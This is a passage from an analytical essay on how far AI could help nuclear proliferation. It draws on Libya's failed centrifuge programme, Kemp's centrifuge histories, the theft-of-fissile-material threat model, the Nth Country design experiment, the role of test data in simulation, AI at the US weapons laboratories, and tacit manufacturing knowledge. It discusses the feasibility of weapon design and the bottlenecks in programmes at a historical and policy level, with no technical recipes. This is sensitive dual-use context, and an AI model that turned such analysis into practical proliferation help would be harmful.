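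In 1995 Libya went back to Khan's network, this time for hardware. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200. By October 2000 it had completed its first successful test of a single machine. Its technicians then began to install three groups of machines. According to the IAEA, none of the groups was complete by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, an earlier account by Hart and Kile, says that the smallest group was complete. Libya had meanwhile ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Large deliveries of parts began in December 2002, but they lacked some of the parts needed for a complete machine.

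The network also supplied documents for designing and manufacturing a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that Libya had done any work with them, and concluded that Libya lacked the ability to design or make a weapon's components. When Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, it had not enriched any uranium. Inspectors who toured its sites that month found unopened crates of equipment.

Hart and Kile attribute the failure to Libya's low "technical absorption capacity", meaning that its scientists and industry could not use what the government bought. Some participants in the disarmament talks described its weapon laboratories as weak, inefficient and demoralised. The foreign expert is perhaps the closest historical parallel to AI technical support. He was available for roughly a decade and, unlike a chatbot, could inspect equipment in person. However, his knowledge was much narrower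 than a frontier model's, and the IAEA does not say how good he was.

The Libyan case has other weaknesses as evidence. Libya lacked parts as well as skill, and it stopped while the largest order of parts was still arriving, so nobody knows what its engineers would have achieved with a full set. Much of the account also comes from Libya itself. For the early centrifuge work, the IAEA says only that Libya's statements are "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm such statements.

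Still, Libya's failure is hard to blame on a lack of documents. A model that only produced more of them would not have helped, but one that could diagnose faults, explain drawings and train technicians might have, provided that there were competent people to train. In 1984, officials turned down an offer because it looked too demanding. They might have accepted it if they had believed, rightly or wrongly, that AI would make up for the skills they lacked. That would fit Allison and Herzog's worry about states that complexity once deterred.

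### Kemp's small national teams

Other countries developed centrifuges with far less outside help than Libya had. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly any state could now do so. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former adviser to the US State Department, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says he also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

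Kemp argues that the technical barrier to building the basic centrifuge of the 1960s slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The machine required the best engineering tools available in the early days of nuclear policy, but ordinary industry has since moved well past them. He concludes that a state can now build one without foreign assistance or materials that export controls could stop, and he says that once-secret studies by the American and British governments support him. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries obtained centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many developing countries could probably match today.

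He would keep export controls because he thinks they still limit the spread of higher-performance centrifuges and of other routes to the bomb. But he wants governments to do more to address the reasons states seek nuclear weapons, such as threats to their security and the status the weapons bring. Peter Jenkins, a former British diplomat, praises the research in LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* but doubts that one article will settle a question that has divided American specialists since 1945.

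Kemp's evidence is strongest on developing a centrifuge. Most of the countries that did so, including Italy and Sweden, stopped short of nuclear weapons. Kemp attributes this to politics, and he may well be right. But a country that stops after developing a centrifuge never has to make weapons material in quantity, so its experience is a weaker guide to how hard it would be to build centrifuges in large numbers, supply them with feed material and keep them running.

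If Kemp is right, most states can already develop a basic centrifuge, so AI would not give them that ability. It could still save them time or let them manage with fewer people, and a smaller team is easier to keep secret. The smaller the teams that Kemp's countries needed, the larger the share of the staff that a modest amount of AI help could replace. For example, a model that did the work of five engineers could replace a quarter of a team of 20, but only 0.25% of a workforce of 2,000.

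Libya's failure is broadly consistent with Kemp's argument. Libya had designs, parts and foreign advice but could not use them, while other countries succeeded with little foreign help. Kemp thinks the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as states whose own institutions held them back. On this account, a state's initial knowledge mattered less than its engineers' ability to try something, find out why it failed and try again.

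Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied the Iraqi and Libyan programmes through archives and interviews, blames their failure on how the two countries were governed. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she argues that dictators of this kind weaken state institutions to keep power in their own hands, which leaves the state unable to manage complex technical work. Language models were good at planning in the Oak Ridge workshop, so they might supply some of the missing project management. They would help much less with the weakened institutions, because a better plan does not make officials report failures honestly to a leader they fear, or protect a laboratory's budget from a rival.

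Iraq's programme almost succeeded, while Libya's did not come close, according to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, a summary of Braut-Hegghammer's research. Modest help from AI would probably have mattered more in Iraq, where a programme with real scientists was already making progress. Analysts assessing where AI could change an outcome should therefore focus on states with competent engineers but weak management. Both kinds of evidence are thinnest for such states, because the Oak Ridge researchers worked in one of the world's best-run laboratories and Libya's technicians had no AI.

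### Theft by a non-state group

A group that stole fissile material would not need the plants that produce it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) says that a non-state group probably could not build a modern nuclear weapon but might be able to build a crude device from information that is already public. If so, the main obstacle is getting the material. States keep most of it in facilities protected by armed guards, fortified barriers and cyber defences.

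Lackner, a former nuclear security officer at the IAEA, and Kara, an AI safety researcher, drew on a project that brought together nuclear security experts and AI developers, two groups that had previously had little contact. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training organisation, ran the project with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers that also funded the workshops. The discussions included two online meetings, in July and October 2025, and consultations with individual experts. The Forum gave its own account in its *Research Update* (January 2026).

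Both accounts describe access to fissile material as the main bottleneck for such a group, ahead of nuclear knowledge. This view was as much an assumption of the project as a finding. Its experts warned that AI's effect on weapons development would be difficult to assess without classified information, so the meetings dealt only with theft from nuclear facilities and sabotage of them. Lackner and Kara present the bottleneck as the general opinion of the field. They cite a 2006 article by Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier for the claim that a group might build a crude device from public information. Both accounts describe the same conversations, so they should not count as independent findings.

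The participants mostly expected AI to accelerate existing threats, more than to create entirely new ones. They thought it would help mainly with gathering information and planning, and that an attack on the most sensitive sites would probably still require physical access. Some questioned how much the latest models add, since earlier software could already sift large amounts of data quickly. Lackner and Kara reply that the models called "frontier" change over time, and that later ones may bring risks that today's do not.

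An accelerant can still be dangerous, depending on how many obstacles it affects. Nuclear sites use several independent layers of protection, known as defence in depth, so an intruder who defeats one still faces the others. If a group has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three layers, its chance of getting past all three is one in 1,000. AI would raise that to one in 500 by doubling the group's chance at one layer, or to one in 125 by doubling it at all three. These numbers are invented, and neither report contains real ones. The Forum calls its own conclusions preliminary and says that developers can hardly set meaningful risk thresholds without realistic information about threats, much of which governments classify.

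The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on what AI models can do. Developers can often identify inherently harmful knowledge in biology or chemistry, but this is harder in nuclear security, where much of the danger lies in ordinary skills used against a protected site. Lackner and Kara likewise expect the responsibility to fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community. The Forum's conclusion is convenient for an industry body whose members build the models, and the source of the workshops' funding is relevant when weighing it.

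Nuclear sites need strong physical security even if AI developers add safeguards to their models, because malicious users can remove safeguards from open-weight models and some developers may never add any. A well-protected store of plutonium is hard to rob whichever model the thieves have used. Lackner and Kara also want developers to stop their models from reconstructing sensitive information about nuclear sites. They ask states to reconsider how much they publish about their facilities and to keep revising their security plans as models improve. Because few people understand both nuclear security and frontier AI, they recommend regular, informal meetings where the two communities can share sensitive information without attribution.

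## Weapon design and nuclear testing

A state or group that has obtained fissile material still needs a weapon design. Design work is mostly reading, calculating and writing code, all of which language models do well, so AI should help more here than at any other stage. But that help matters little if design never held programmes back. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory investigated whether design was an obstacle.

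### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth country to test a nuclear bomb, in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state came next. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists to act as that country's weapon designers. The laboratory wanted to know what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could do using only unclassified technology, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University, has published the declassified records, including the project's 1967 summary report.

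Two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could read anything in the open literature, use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help. They had to avoid classified information, and they could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, because its members feared that an expert's visible reaction might give something away. The physicists held security clearances because, under American law, any weapon design they produced would be secret from the moment they created it.

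Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosion that, in small numbers, would give a small country more influence in foreign relations. In the scenario, the country could afford only one fissile material. They could have designed a uranium weapon much sooner, but they chose plutonium, partly because the plutonium weapon had more potential for development and partly because it was a more interesting problem. A critique of the experiment by F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

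The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took about three calendar years and three person-years of labour. The physicists had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final one in late 1966, and were ready for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing the CIA, the State Department and other agencies before anyone told them whether their design would have worked. Dobson later recalled James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapon designer, saying that the device "would have made a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

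In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department memo written at the time, Fulton warned that the result had fairly serious implications for arms control. If a weapon can be designed from open publications, efforts to stop the spread of weapons have to concentrate on materials and equipment.

The experiment is strong evidence that design need not be a bottleneck for a state with good physicists, but it is a single trial. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quartile of Americans with physics doctorates. Outsiders also cannot check the verdict, because government reviewers removed the bibliography, the main conclusions and most of the design from the published report. The National Security Archive, which campaigns for disclosure, finds that decision hard to criticize.

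The better-known case of John Aristotle Phillips is weaker evidence. According to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, Phillips was a Princeton undergraduate in 1976 when he wrote a paper on how to design a bomb from public information, and the government classified it. This shows that officials took his paper seriously, but a student paper lacks the calculations and expert examiners that three years of work at Livermore provided.

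### What the paper design left undone

The Livermore physicists did not have to make anything. An appendix to their report estimated what their imaginary country would need to produce five to ten weapons a year, and found that the main expense would be producing the plutonium. The production facilities would cost about $60 million in the dollars of the day, plus about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The country would also need factories and workshops for the rest of the weapon.

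The design took three person-years. If the production facilities employed 300 people, they would use that much labour in less than four days. Design was also a small part of the Manhattan Project, where Los Alamos accounted for 4 per cent of spending. The labour comparison is less distorted by wartime haste and parallel methods, but it relies on a rough estimate by people who had never built such facilities on a small country's budget.

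The physicists' design was also too big for a missile, although an aircraft or truck could have carried it. A state that wanted missile warheads would therefore have needed further design work.

Frank told his audiences that after the Second World War, many people believed the secret of the atomic bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer. An AI-generated design would have the same limitation. Even if it were correct, its owners might be unable to judge whether a substitution would work or explain why a part failed.

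### What a language model could add

If an AI model had instantly done all the work of the Nth Country Experiment, it would have saved three person-years of labour and at most three calendar years. A state starting from scratch would probably save no time, because it would still be waiting for its fissile material. A hedging state that already has the material could save more, but it may have finished its design, because a few physicists can do that work quietly in an office.

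The saving looks even smaller because a good team could already manage with today's publications and computers alone. The basic science of the bomb is about 80 years old. The Livermore physicists thought they had an advantage over the much more distinguished scientists of wartime Los Alamos because they knew that a bomb was possible and could read a large technical literature published since 1945. A team today has another six decades of publications, and its laptops are far faster than any computer at Livermore in 1964.

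A weaker team has more to gain from AI. Frank's three physicists were unusually able, and many states and nearly all terrorist groups would struggle to recruit people as capable. If a model raised ordinary engineers to that standard, more states and groups could produce a credible design. When asked decades later about terrorists, Selden said that a group could develop a weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". AI might supply some of the technical skill, but the group would still need the resources, including fissile material.

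A weaker team would also find it harder to tell whether the model was right. Dobson and Selden were capable physicists, yet they didn't know whether their design would work until weapon designers with access to classified knowledge checked it. A proliferator has no such reviewers, and a model trained on public text cannot replace them because its training data doesn't include the classified answers. Asking several models would help less than it seems, since they are trained on many of the same publications and may repeat the same mistake. At the Oak Ridge workshop described earlier, a model recommended a plausible method that specialists had already rejected because of unpublished data.

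That workshop took place in May 2025, so some of its results are out of date. Allison and Herzog run scenarios in which technologies useful to proliferators double in capability every 36, 25 or 7 months. Over the 17 months to October 2026, capability would have grown by a factor of 1.4 at the slowest rate and 5.4 at the fastest. The index behind these rates is abstract and doesn't measure any particular skill, but the range still shows how quickly trials of AI models become outdated.

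The errors caused by missing data are the most likely of the Oak Ridge failures to persist in the models of late 2026. Those models' high scores in mathematics and physics do not establish that they are skilled at weapon design. Allison and Herzog caution that test scores can mislead and that complex, high-stakes work still needs human review. The most relevant evidence comes from examiners who know the classified answers, as in the NNSA's assessments of models from the AI company Anthropic.

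### What a nuclear test tells a programme

A nuclear test shows whether a device explodes and how much energy it releases. Designers can also compare measurements of the explosion with their predictions and correct their calculations for the next design. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was much smaller than outside experts had expected, and the country later conducted five more tests.

Testing uses up scarce material and is risky for a new nuclear state. A country with enough material for three weapons uses a third of it to test one. Foreign monitors will probably detect the explosion, and the state may face sanctions or an attack before it has built any more weapons.

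Some countries have relied on nuclear weapons they had never tested. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first, because its makers were confident it would work. They were less sure of their plutonium design, so they had tested it in New Mexico three weeks earlier. South Africa secretly built six weapons and later dismantled them, and it is not known to have tested any. A first weapon can be large and inefficient, which leaves its designers more room for error. It can also deter an enemy who only thinks it will probably work.

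Dobson and Selden similarly considered their own design credible without a test, but saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". Thermonuclear weapons, which use a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion, are much more complicated and can release far more energy. The two men made that judgement in 1967, when computers were primitive, and they had no experience of thermonuclear design. Still, it suggests that the need for a test depends on how ambitious the design is.

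### Why simulations need test data

A simulation uses equations and measured properties of materials to calculate how a design should behave. Some of those properties are hard to measure under the extreme conditions of a nuclear explosion, so designers use approximations and adjust them until the results agree with experiments. A simulation that has matched many tests is fairly reliable for similar designs, but its errors may be large for a design unlike anything tested. Designers can't tell how large those errors are from the simulation alone.

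AI can make the problem worse because it produces many more designs to test in the simulation. Suppose a model generates 1,000 designs, of which ten would work. Nine of the ten good designs pass an unreliable simulation, but so do 99 of the 990 bad ones. Of the 108 designs that pass, only one in 12 would work. If the model generates 10,000 designs at the same rates, 1,080 pass, and still only one in 12 would work.

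Suppose test data have improved the simulation so that it approves only one in 1,000 bad designs. From the original 1,000 designs, it approves the same nine good ones and about one bad one, so an approved design has a 90 per cent chance of working. The numbers are invented, and a competent team would start with better designs. But the improvement in this example comes entirely from test data, not from generating more designs.

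Newcomers can get some data without a nuclear explosion by testing parts of a weapon or using substitute materials. Such experiments can reveal many mistakes. AI could help choose the most informative ones and interpret the results, which might reduce the number a programme needs. However, these experiments do not show how the complete weapon behaves when it explodes.

### AI at the American weapons laboratories

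The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992. Its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, use results from earlier tests to check simulations of ageing warheads and new designs. The laboratories are therefore the best place to see what AI can do for designers who already have data, facilities and skilled staff.

In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that all three laboratories share. Its planned uses included research on how plutonium ages, which affects how long existing warheads remain reliable. The NNSA's acting administrator said that the agency was already using AI to analyse diagnostic data, plan experiments and improve how its facilities run. In October, The Washington Times (2025) reported that David Beck, then the nominee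 to run the NNSA's weapons programmes, had told Congress in writing that the agency used AI in maintaining and modernising every type of warhead in the stockpile.

Three months after the Los Alamos announcement, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy, the laboratories' parent department, to build a shared AI platform for research. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the department published 26 challenges for the platform. Most concern civil science and industry, but Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven that deal with nuclear weapons and national security.

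In the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, the challenge closest to weapon design is "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research." AI would search the results of old weapons tests and classified experiments, along with unclassified research that survives only in handwritten notes, paper files and photographs. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Scientific American that the archive no doubt holds interesting material that nobody has found. Another challenge would automate the scheduling and control of experiments at sites such as a Los Alamos facility that uses giant X-ray machines to film tests on mock materials. A third would speed up the transfer of new designs to factories.

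The programme is growing quickly. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in its first year, across civil and military research. In July 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos. The agency has also approved its first cloud service for secret nuclear weapons data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. In the same article, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams said that the government can no longer set the pace in AI because industry now invests so much more in it.

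The model is therefore the part of the laboratories' system that others can most easily obtain. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, four months before Los Alamos announced its installation. A foreign programme could use much the same model, although Williams wrote in War on the Rocks that the commercial model behind the Aires Tide test vehicle had safeguards specially configured for national security work. The foreign programme could not get the American test records, or the staff who know which ones to trust. Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group that monitors Livermore, likewise attributes the laboratory's importance in Genesis to its combination of classified data, experimental facilities and computing power.

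It is unclear how much faster AI has made American weapon design. The enthusiastic claims come from the government and its suppliers. OpenAI's Kevin Weil, for instance, said during a visit to Los Alamos that scientific work that once took years could be done in months. Lin is more restrained and calls AI "just another way of doing computers".

The NNSA's budget suggests that design is a small part of the cost even for a country with all these advantages. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that the agency requested $27.4 billion for weapons activities in the 2027 fiscal year. This includes $4.9 billion to produce plutonium cores, almost ten times the $499 million for a new programme to design and prototype advanced systems quickly. The comparison understates spending on design because individual warheads have their own budgets, including $913 million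 requested for the W87-1. The United States is also rebuilding its factories on a scale that no newcomer would need. But even if AI makes designing a warhead cheaper, a country still has to pay for the buildings and machines that produce it.

### Could simulation speed up breakout?

Allison and Herzog include "simulation-driven warhead design" among the advances that may let proliferators speed up nuclear breakout, the move from being able to build a weapon to having one. They note that many of the tools are open source or on sale, and that simulation could help a state avoid tests that outsiders might observe. They write that within a few years, open-source AI might make it possible to design weapons entirely on computers.

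AI could most plausibly speed up weapon development in an advanced state that has fissile material and engineers but has never worked on a weapon. Such a state is no longer waiting for material, so time saved on design and experiments could bring the weapon closer. Its staff could also recognise many of a model's mistakes. Even a few months could matter a great deal to governments trying to respond.

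The claim is weaker where simulation has to replace a nuclear test. A state that wants a simple first weapon may not need a test, as South Africa's programme suggests, so AI would not be the reason it could skip one. Testing matters much more for a thermonuclear weapon, but the state's simulations would lack the data that make them trustworthy. Simulation could help more between these extremes, for example in shrinking a proven kind of fission weapon to fit a missile. Even then, the state would need good data from non-nuclear experiments, and its leaders would have to accept some risk of failure.

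Allison and Herzog's mathematical model does not show how much time simulation would save, because it combines AI, advanced manufacturing and other technologies into one index of what proliferators can do and does not estimate the effect of faster design separately. They also write that design tasks "compress quickly, but material throughput and physics impose hard stops". The Nth Country Experiment suggests that design was already a fairly short task by 1967, at least for able physicists, which would leave less time for AI to save.

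AI may have a larger effect on what leaders believe. A government without experienced weapon designers might see a polished simulation, take it as proof that its weapon would work, and then start a programme or threaten a neighbour. Lin warns that many people treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". He was speaking mainly about assessing nuclear attacks, but a leader who has never seen a weapon tested could make the same mistake about a design. Even a flawed design might start a crisis, because the neighbour could not safely assume that the weapon would fail.

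## Precision manufacture, skilled people and unwritten know-how

A weapon design is useful only to a programme that can make the parts. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment never had to make any, and Libya had weapon documents it could not use. How much AI could help with this work depends partly on whether the necessary skill has been written down, since language models learn mostly from text. It also depends on who manages the work and what machines they can get.

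### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports that Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. Riding a bicycle, for example, takes tacit knowledge, because people don't learn to balance by watching others ride.

The same thing happens in science. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. But other laboratories often needed one of his former students to build their own, according to Dennis's 2013 article *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work.

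Nuclear weapons also depend on tacit knowledge, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They reasoned that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a limited sense have "uninvented" the bomb, and a government that wanted it back would have to rediscover much of what earlier designers knew. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) likewise counts the loss of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

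MacKenzie's 1996 book *Knowing Machines* contains a longer version of the argument, which begins with how badly the wartime physicists underestimated the job. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the material was available. Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and a few younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, in autumn 1942, had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

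Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos. Much of the rest came from engineering problems that had looked simple. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that technological skill turned out to matter as much as nuclear physics.

### Ten years to train a designer

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapon designers, who said they still relied heavily on personal judgement even though, by the late 1980s, they had large computer programs and the results of decades of tests. A new designer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the country had about 50 good designers, and another estimated about 70.

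Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, who reviewed their calculations and interpretations of test results. One designer tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Dennis also reports that training takes about ten years, but he draws on MacKenzie and Spinardi's research, so he does not confirm the figure independently.

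The designers had reasons to stress their own importance. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a belief that only experienced people could keep the weapons reliable helped their case. MacKenzie answers that the minority at the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The laboratories' computer specialists did not deny it either, though they might have been expected to defend their programs.

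A bigger problem with applying their testimony to proliferation is that they worked on compact, highly efficient weapons with little room for error, while a newcomer's first weapon could be larger and more forgiving. Ten years is therefore a poor estimate of how long a first design team needs, but their testimony still shows that written records were not enough even for people with full access to them.

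### Copies that took longer than the original

If written knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been much faster than the first. MacKenzie gives approximate dates for the programmes that succeeded, and the last column below is the difference between each programme's dates.

| Country | Start of development | First test or weapon | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
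| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| Israel | about 1957 (uncertain) | about 1968 (uncertain) | 11 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |

No later country was as fast as the United States. The first four programmes took just over four years on average, and the other four took nine and a half.

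The Soviet Union and Britain both tried to copy an American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, thought a copy would be safer than his own team's design. When he asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Soviet scientists still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

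Besides documents, Britain had over 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos as members of its wartime mission. Some of them wrote a manual from memory so that their colleagues could avoid repeating the American work. They could list the bomb's components but often did not know how to make them. A 1944 plan had expected all of Britain's atomic research to need fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The bomb they tested that year was not an exact copy of the American design.

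Pakistan may be a later example. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a detailed design that China had already tested, yet Pakistani engineers reportedly took several years to master part of it. One official said that having a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

The dates cannot show how long the weapon work itself took, because every country in the table also had to produce fissile material, and some had less money or urgency than the wartime United States. In Britain, other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie accepts that nobody can work out from this history how many months it takes to design a weapon. The individual cases are better evidence than the averages, because in them capable teams with good documents still had to repeat much of the practical work.

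### Each newcomer has managed to relearn it

However, all these countries succeeded. The Soviet, French and Chinese teams had little or no personal contact with designers from an earlier programme, and they rebuilt the missing knowledge themselves. The first tests outside the United States also all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie admits counts against a strong version of his argument. North Korea's weak first test in 2006 is a possible exception.

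Livermore, an American laboratory that opened in 1952, had more trouble, although its staff had access to the written records of Los Alamos. Its first two test devices failed badly in 1953, and it had no success until 1955. But its designers had deliberately tried something new, so their failures are better evidence of the risks of novelty than of the difficulty of repeating a known design.

Later programmes also began with advantages the Americans lacked. They knew a bomb was possible, and they could concentrate on one route. A civil nuclear industry could give their engineers practice in handling radioactive metals and calculating chain reactions. Four countries followed the United States from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them did so faster than the Americans had, so tacit knowledge may matter most for the first weapon.

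Over time, equipment also replaces some skills. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA. It once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. A programme today can likewise buy computers and instruments that the first programmes had to invent.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme without stopping it. AI could reduce much of that delay, because most of it comes from trial and error. Suppose a team needs ten attempts to make a difficult part, and each attempt takes two months of workshop time and a month of analysis, for a total of 30 months. If AI makes the analysis instant, the total falls to 20 months. If its advice also cuts the number of attempts to six, the total falls to 12. Reducing the number of attempts saves nearly as much time as speeding up the analysis,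 but it depends on the model having some information about why parts fail in practice.

### Bad management

The political scientist Jacques Hymans explains slow programmes differently. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that weapons projects depend on scientists and engineers who are free to use their professional judgement. Leaders in states with weak institutions tend to interfere, set unrealistic deadlines and reward loyalty over competence, so good people leave or stop trying. Such states made up a larger share of later proliferators, which would explain why programmes became slower even as technology spread.

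MacKenzie's dates fit this pattern, and they would fit it better if he had included the failures. Iraq began in the mid-1970s and had no weapon by 1991, and Libya tried for about two decades without enriching any uranium. But later proliferators also faced stricter controls and had to hide more of their work, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. India and Israel also took a long time by MacKenzie's dates, and neither obviously had the kind of government Hymans blames.

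The Manhattan Project shows how much good management can achieve. Dennis gives much of the credit to General Leslie Groves, who had built the Pentagon and knew how to assemble people and supplies on a huge scale. Before Groves, the science administrator Vannevar Bush had set up three National Academy of Sciences committees to study whether a bomb was practical. Bush went back to President Roosevelt for approval only after the third committee concluded it was. An AI model could have drafted Groves's schedules, but it could not have given Bush's proposal the academy's authority.

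AI labour could make a badly managed weapons programme less likely to fail. A government that drives away or demoralises its engineers could use models to do some of their calculations and paperwork. A leader who distrusts his officials could also use a model to assess whether their progress reports are credible.

Yet officials who hide failures from a leader they fear would also hide them from the model. Someone also has to decide which projects get money and when to abandon a failing approach. A leader who thinks AI has made experts replaceable may treat the remaining experts worse, even though the programme needs them to catch the model's mistakes. AI labour should therefore help most in programmes that have too few engineers, and much less in those that ignore the good engineers they have.

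### Would AI spread know-how, or would states fail to absorb it?

Allison and Herzog expect AI to let people acquire quickly the tacit knowledge that once took years of practice. They think models trained on scientific papers, simulation data and technical manuals may be able to guide less experienced staff through weaponisation. They report that Montgomery doubts states will absorb AI easily, because weak institutions and the need for tacit knowledge held back earlier technologies.

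Allison and Herzog's view is more plausible if much so-called tacit knowledge is written knowledge that a particular team lacks. MacKenzie concedes that the Los Alamos physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. A model trained on the literature of those fields could supply it immediately. The model could also suggest why a particular attempt went wrong, which a book cannot do.

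An AI model would have more trouble teaching skills that people learn by sight and touch. A technician could show it the work through a camera and ask for advice, but it could judge only what the camera shows, and weapons plants do not publish recordings of their best technicians for it to learn from. It would probably be more useful for teaching ordinary machining than work with plutonium.

Allison and Herzog reply that most states already have people who can use AI. That is true of chatbots, but less clear for AI in a secret weapons programme, where few people may know about the work and security officers may forbid outside software. Bajema and Zarka add that AI experts rarely work in the same teams as nuclear engineering experts, and that rivalry or poor coordination between offices can derail ambitious projects.

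Allison and Herzog describe similar obstacles among nuclear inspectors, where promising algorithms may sit unused for years because of bureaucracy, worries about sovereignty and lengthy validation. They treat this mainly as a reason detection could fall behind. But a weapons programme is also part of a government and may suffer the same delays. Unlike an international agency, however, it can adopt a tool on a single leader's order, without asking other states.

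Evidence from civil industry could help settle the dispute. If Allison and Herzog are right, companies that use AI to take up an unfamiliar kind of precision manufacturing should need fewer attempts to reach acceptable quality and fewer veterans to teach them. Weapons programmes should also lose interest in hiring foreign specialists. Dennis, citing a 2011 IAEA report, writes that Iran appears to have hired a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor. If a programme today filled a similar gap in expertise with AI alone, that would be strong evidence for Allison and Herzog's view.

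If Montgomery is right, organisations with the same models should get very different results, with well-run ones pulling ahead and badly run ones working at much the same pace as before. A controlled trial of novices on a demanding workshop task, like the one researchers have run in a biology laboratory, could isolate AI's effect on individuals. But it would provide little evidence about whether a whole institution can use a new tool effectively.

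For now, the historical evidence favors Montgomery's argument. Iraq and Libya acquired a great deal of technology and used it badly. But they could not ask that technology questions, as users can with AI, and Allison and Herzog are right that this difference could matter. Their article models what would happen if AI removed the know-how barrier, without testing whether it can.

### Why good parts are hard to make

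Every manufactured part differs a little from its drawing, and the tolerance is how much difference the designer can accept. When tolerances are tight, ordinary machines and methods produce too many bad parts, and small errors in several parts can add up in the finished assembly.

Having many parts makes this worse. Suppose a product has 1,000 parts, all of which must work, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being good. If defects are independent, the product has only a 37 per cent chance of having none. If each part instead has a 99.99 per cent chance of being good, that rises to 90 per cent. These numbers are invented. In practice many small defects are harmless, but it takes someone with the right knowledge to tell which ones.

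American factories could not fully solve this problem with written rules. MacKenzie reports that when a component had a nick or scratch, the factory could send a description to the weapons laboratories, where a designer judged whether the defect mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled about 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon. Throwing away or fully testing every scratched part would have cost too much.

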